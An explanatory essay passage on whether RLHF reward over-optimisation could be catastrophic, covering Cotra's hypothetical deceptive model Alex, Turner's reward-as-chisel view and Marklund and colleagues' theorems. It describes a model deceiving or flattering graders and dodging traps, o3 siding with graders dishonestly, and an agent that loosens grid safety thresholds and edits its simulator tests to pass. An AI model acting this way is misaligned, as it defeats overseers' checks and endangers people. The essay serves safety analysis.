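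Retraining might also leave the cause of the problem in place. In *Appendices*, a supplement to her 2022 essay on AI takeover, Ajeya Cotra considers a hypothetical model called Alex, which understands that people are grading it and tries to get high scores. If Alex deceives people, its developers might respond by having better-informed people grade its honesty towards less-informed ones. Sixth-graders would grade how it treats third-graders, ninth-graders how it treats sixth-graders, and so on, in the hope that Alex learns to be honest with everyone.

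Alex could instead identify the best-informed graders the company can employ and always write for them. Cotra compares this with a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s. Even if the Church used only its most brilliant scholars as graders, complete honesty would not earn the highest reward where those scholars were wrong.

Cotra raises similar doubts about other remedies. Graders with varied opinions might cancel out some of each other's biases, but flattery works on almost everyone. Developers could set traps in which Alex seems able to hack its own scores, and punish it for trying. Alex would then probably try less often, but it might also learn to tell traps from real opportunities. In her view, these measures change which behaviour earns the most reward, but Alex would still be pursuing reward.

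The argument assumes that a model would acquire this motive. Cotra wrote that models at the time lacked the awareness of their situation needed to test this assumption. Newer models are better suited to such tests. Tests on o3 found a growing tendency to side with the grader, even when that meant being dishonest, while a similar test on OLMo 3 found no such trend. The motive therefore seems possible but not inevitable.

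### Does the reward model have to be unexploitable?

Larger reward models trained on more data generally lead to better policies, which supports the fourth step. But a determined attacker can still usually fool a very large reward model, and the policy it grades will improve as well. Studies disagree on whether larger policies over-optimise sooner. A larger reward model may also imitate its labellers more closely, including their mistakes.

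Over-optimisation is also a concern because the reward model's score is the training signal. If the policy can raise its score by exploiting an error in the reward model, training rewards it for doing so, even if it understands nothing about the reward model. When a second AI system only inspects the finished policy and nobody trains on its verdicts, the policy gains nothing during training by fooling it. But if developers keep retraining the policy until it passes inspection, training can reward it for exploiting the inspector's errors in much the same way.

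Optimists can answer that the reward model only needs to be right about what the policy currently writes, not about every possible text, and developers can keep labelling what it writes. Whether this works depends largely on how well each correction generalises. Suppose a policy could find 1,000 kinds of exploit. If each round of new labels removes one, developers need 1,000 rounds to remove them all, but if each round removes half of those that remain, only about one is left after ten rounds.

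Fresh labels can repair the reward model's own errors at a reasonable cost, but they reinforce errors that the labellers share. Bukharin and colleagues built an attacker that soon stopped working once the reward model was trained on attacks. Ziegler and colleagues' summariser, however, kept copying despite repeated retraining, because the labellers approved of the copies.

Alex Turner argues that alignment doesn't need a grader that can't be exploited. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he criticises the common plan of writing an objective that captures what people want, then building an AI system whose only goal is to score well on it. If the objective is an expert's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce, such a system aims for a high estimate rather than for diamonds, so it will look for plans that fool the expert. Turner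 is 95% confident that objectives of this kind will always have such loopholes for a superintelligent system to find.

Turner's alternative is to stop expecting the reward to be the goal. In reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. He compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. If a model produces diamonds because it has come to value them, rewarding it will strengthen that motive, even if maximising the reward without limit would be terrible. He adds that people acquired their values without a perfect grader.

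If Turner is right, the existence of exploits matters much less than how often training rewards them while a model's motives are forming. Doomimir expects that to happen often. He says that labellers will make mistakes, and that each mistake favours a model that predicts what they will approve over one that does what they meant. He calls predicting approval in this way "playing the training game". Turner's view depends on the intended motive appearing early and earning reward reliably, while Doomimir's depends on the model being able to represent its graders and on their errors being frequent enough that training rewards it for doing so.

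### A theorem about very capable agents

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) states a version of the pessimistic argument precisely enough to prove it. A designer's true preferences $r^*$ give every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent gets only a proxy reward $\hat r$, which could be a program or a reward model fitted to comparisons. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

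They define catastrophe using two baselines. One is the contemporary value $V_0$, the most that a policy can achieve on average if it contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, which is useless but does no harm because it just falls over and lies there.

The primordial value $\bar V$ is the most the designer can get from an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's preferences, such as the output of an untrained reward model. A superintelligent robot with that goal might rearrange the world to maximise an arbitrary score. Marklund and colleagues expect $\bar V$ to be close to zero and far below $V_0$. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ chosen between $\bar V$ and $V_0$.

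Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's preferences that a proxy must contain to keep such an agent above the threshold. A simplified case, close to one of their examples, shows where this minimum comes from. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, with a value of 1, and the rest have a value of 0. Outcomes fall at random into $L$ groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The agent knows which group this is, though the designer doesn't, and it brings about the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward.

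If the proxy contains no information, that outcome is safe 0.1% of the time. To raise this to 50% in one group, the proxy needs at least

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.999} \approx 4 \text{ bits}$$

of information about the designer's preferences. One group's outcomes reveal nothing about another's, so the proxy needs about $4L$ bits altogether. If any particular outcome is attainable in only one environment in a billion, $L$ is a billion and the proxy needs 4 billion bits.

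The general theorem has the same form:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\max}}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the true preferences and the proxy, which is at most the number of bits the designer supplies. $\text{Bern}(p)$ is a biased coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when an agent maximises the unrelated reward. In each environment, a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome with some highest probability. Averaging this probability over environments gives one number for each outcome, and $p_{\max}$ is the largest of these numbers. The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are drawn independently from one distribution, and that the designer's preferences are independent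 of what is attainable.

A comparison label supplies at most one bit, so 4 billion bits would take at least 4 billion comparisons, more than 250 times as many as the 15 million used for WorldPM. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement could be far larger, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. But a reward model usually starts as a language model, so it also has information from its pretraining text, which contains a great deal about what people want.

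The assumption that outcomes are independent is hard to accept, because it means that what a reward model learns about one outcome never helps it judge another. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which all outcomes in a cluster have the same value but different clusters are independent. The result now depends on how often an agent could reach some outcome in a given cluster. They argue that this would be as rare as reaching any single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments.

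Much of the argument depends on that claim. Suppose a cluster contains a trillion outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a billion. If all of them are attainable in the same environments, the agent can reach the cluster in only one environment in a billion, and the bound stays at about 4 billion bits. If their attainability is independent, about 1,000 are attainable in any given environment, so the agent can nearly always reach the cluster and the bound falls to about 4 bits.

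For many goals, the second case seems closer to the truth. An electricity grid can run safely in many slightly different ways, and some of them are probably available in most circumstances. If the bound is low, the theorem gives no reason to think that safety requires an impossible amount of information, though it doesn't prove that a few bits would be enough.

Their last theorem concerns an agent of limited capability. It chooses a distribution $P$ over policies that maximises

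$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim P}\big[\hat R(\pi)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

where $\hat R(\pi)$ is a policy's expected proxy reward and $P_0$ spreads probability evenly over the best uninformed policies. This closely resembles the RLHF objective with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ give better results than $V_0$, provided that some of the uninformed policies can turn out better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law".

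The covariance rule helps to explain why true performance rises before it falls in an over-optimisation curve. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, true performance changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and proxy reward among the starting policies. A proxy that contains a little information about the true reward can make that covariance positive on average, so the first small amount of optimisation helps. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and doesn't give the size of the improvement or the point at which to stop.

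### How bad would a catastrophe be?

The same researchers have also proposed a way to measure degrees of catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, start with the baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$, the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. Anything below that is harmful, but a robot that knocks over a vase has not caused a catastrophe. They therefore add a second reference point, the orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$. This is the value of a sequence of states that is independent of the designer's preferences and otherwise as simple as possible, meaning that the shortest computer program can describe its distribution. Performance $V$ is then catastrophic to degree $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, if

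$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

The main illustration is the computer game Minecraft, in which players spend a long time building a city out of blocks. A random arrangement of blocks would contain no city, so moving from the baseline to the orthogonal value means losing everything the players built. A designer with a phobia of spiders would find a city of giant spider-shaped buildings even worse, but an agent is unlikely to build one unless it is malicious, and the definition is meant for agents that are indifferent to what people want.

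In a simpler example on a grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the baseline value comes from how good things already are, and 3.7 from people continuing to improve them. An agent that froze everything in place would score 4.1, which is catastrophic to degree 0.47, so the definition counts lost progress as well as destruction.

Known RLHF failures are tiny on a scale where the worst outcome is the loss of everything people have built. If a summariser writes nothing but "pls halp", its developers discard it and little else changes. A chatbot that encourages someone's delusions does real harm, but the harm is minute on that scale.

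Because the measure uses expected performance, a system can also count as beneficial despite a serious risk. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of reducing everything to the orthogonal value, and otherwise improves on the baseline by 2% of the gap between the baseline and the orthogonal value. Its expected performance is about 1% of the gap above the baseline, so it counts as beneficial. Someone could accept both the definition and Belrose and Pope's estimate of a 1% risk of extinction and still think the risk was far too high.

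### Does RLHF meet the theorem's conditions?

Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that AI developers now produce, including those produced through RLHF. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensor readings, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its reward increases, but a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely.

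The argument that over-optimisation is harmless is strongest when a reward model scores one chat response at a time and the policy's text affects nothing except its score. An untrained policy would write gibberish, and so, most likely, would a perfect maximiser of an untrained reward model's score. Both would be useless and harmless, so the two baselines would be about equal, and neither would be catastrophically worse than the other. The argument gets weaker as people act on the text, or as the policy gains tools that let it act directly.

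The theorem also assumes an agent that maximises its proxy completely. Developers instead train a policy for a limited number of steps, usually with a KL penalty, and then deploy it with fixed weights. Such a policy may not be maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open the question of when a system with fixed weights is safe. Doomimir thinks that any sufficiently powerful system will search for ways to reach goals of its own. Simplicia answers that this depends on empirical facts about deep learning, which we can't settle in advance through philosophy.

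The last important condition is that the reward stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could do better by using feedback on its actions, questions about outcomes it is unsure of, and the environment to keep learning what people want. That could avoid the theorem's conclusion, provided people recognise a bad outcome and have time to respond.

The table sets out what each side needs to be true.

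| Issue | Over-optimisation is harmless if | It could be catastrophic if | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reward measures | Only the text matters | The reward depends on effects in the world | Most reward models score text, but Meta trained a chatbot to earn predicted reactions from users |
| How far the policy goes | It stays close to the reference model and this keeps it safe | It maximises the score, or finds harmful responses nearby | Ordinary runs stop far short of a maximum, but a small KL divergence can conceal a dangerous change |
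| Whether people correct the reward | They recognise exploits and label them as bad | They approve of the exploits | Two rounds of training on attacks stopped an attacker; 19 rounds of fresh labels did not stop copying |
| What the policy learns to pursue | It learns narrow habits or the intended goal | It learns to seek high scores in general | o3 followed its grader more as training went on; OLMo 3 showed no such trend |

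These conditions can change separately. Giving a chatbot access to email and a bank account changes what its output can do without altering its reward model, so an exploit that once produced only an irritating answer could then cost someone money.
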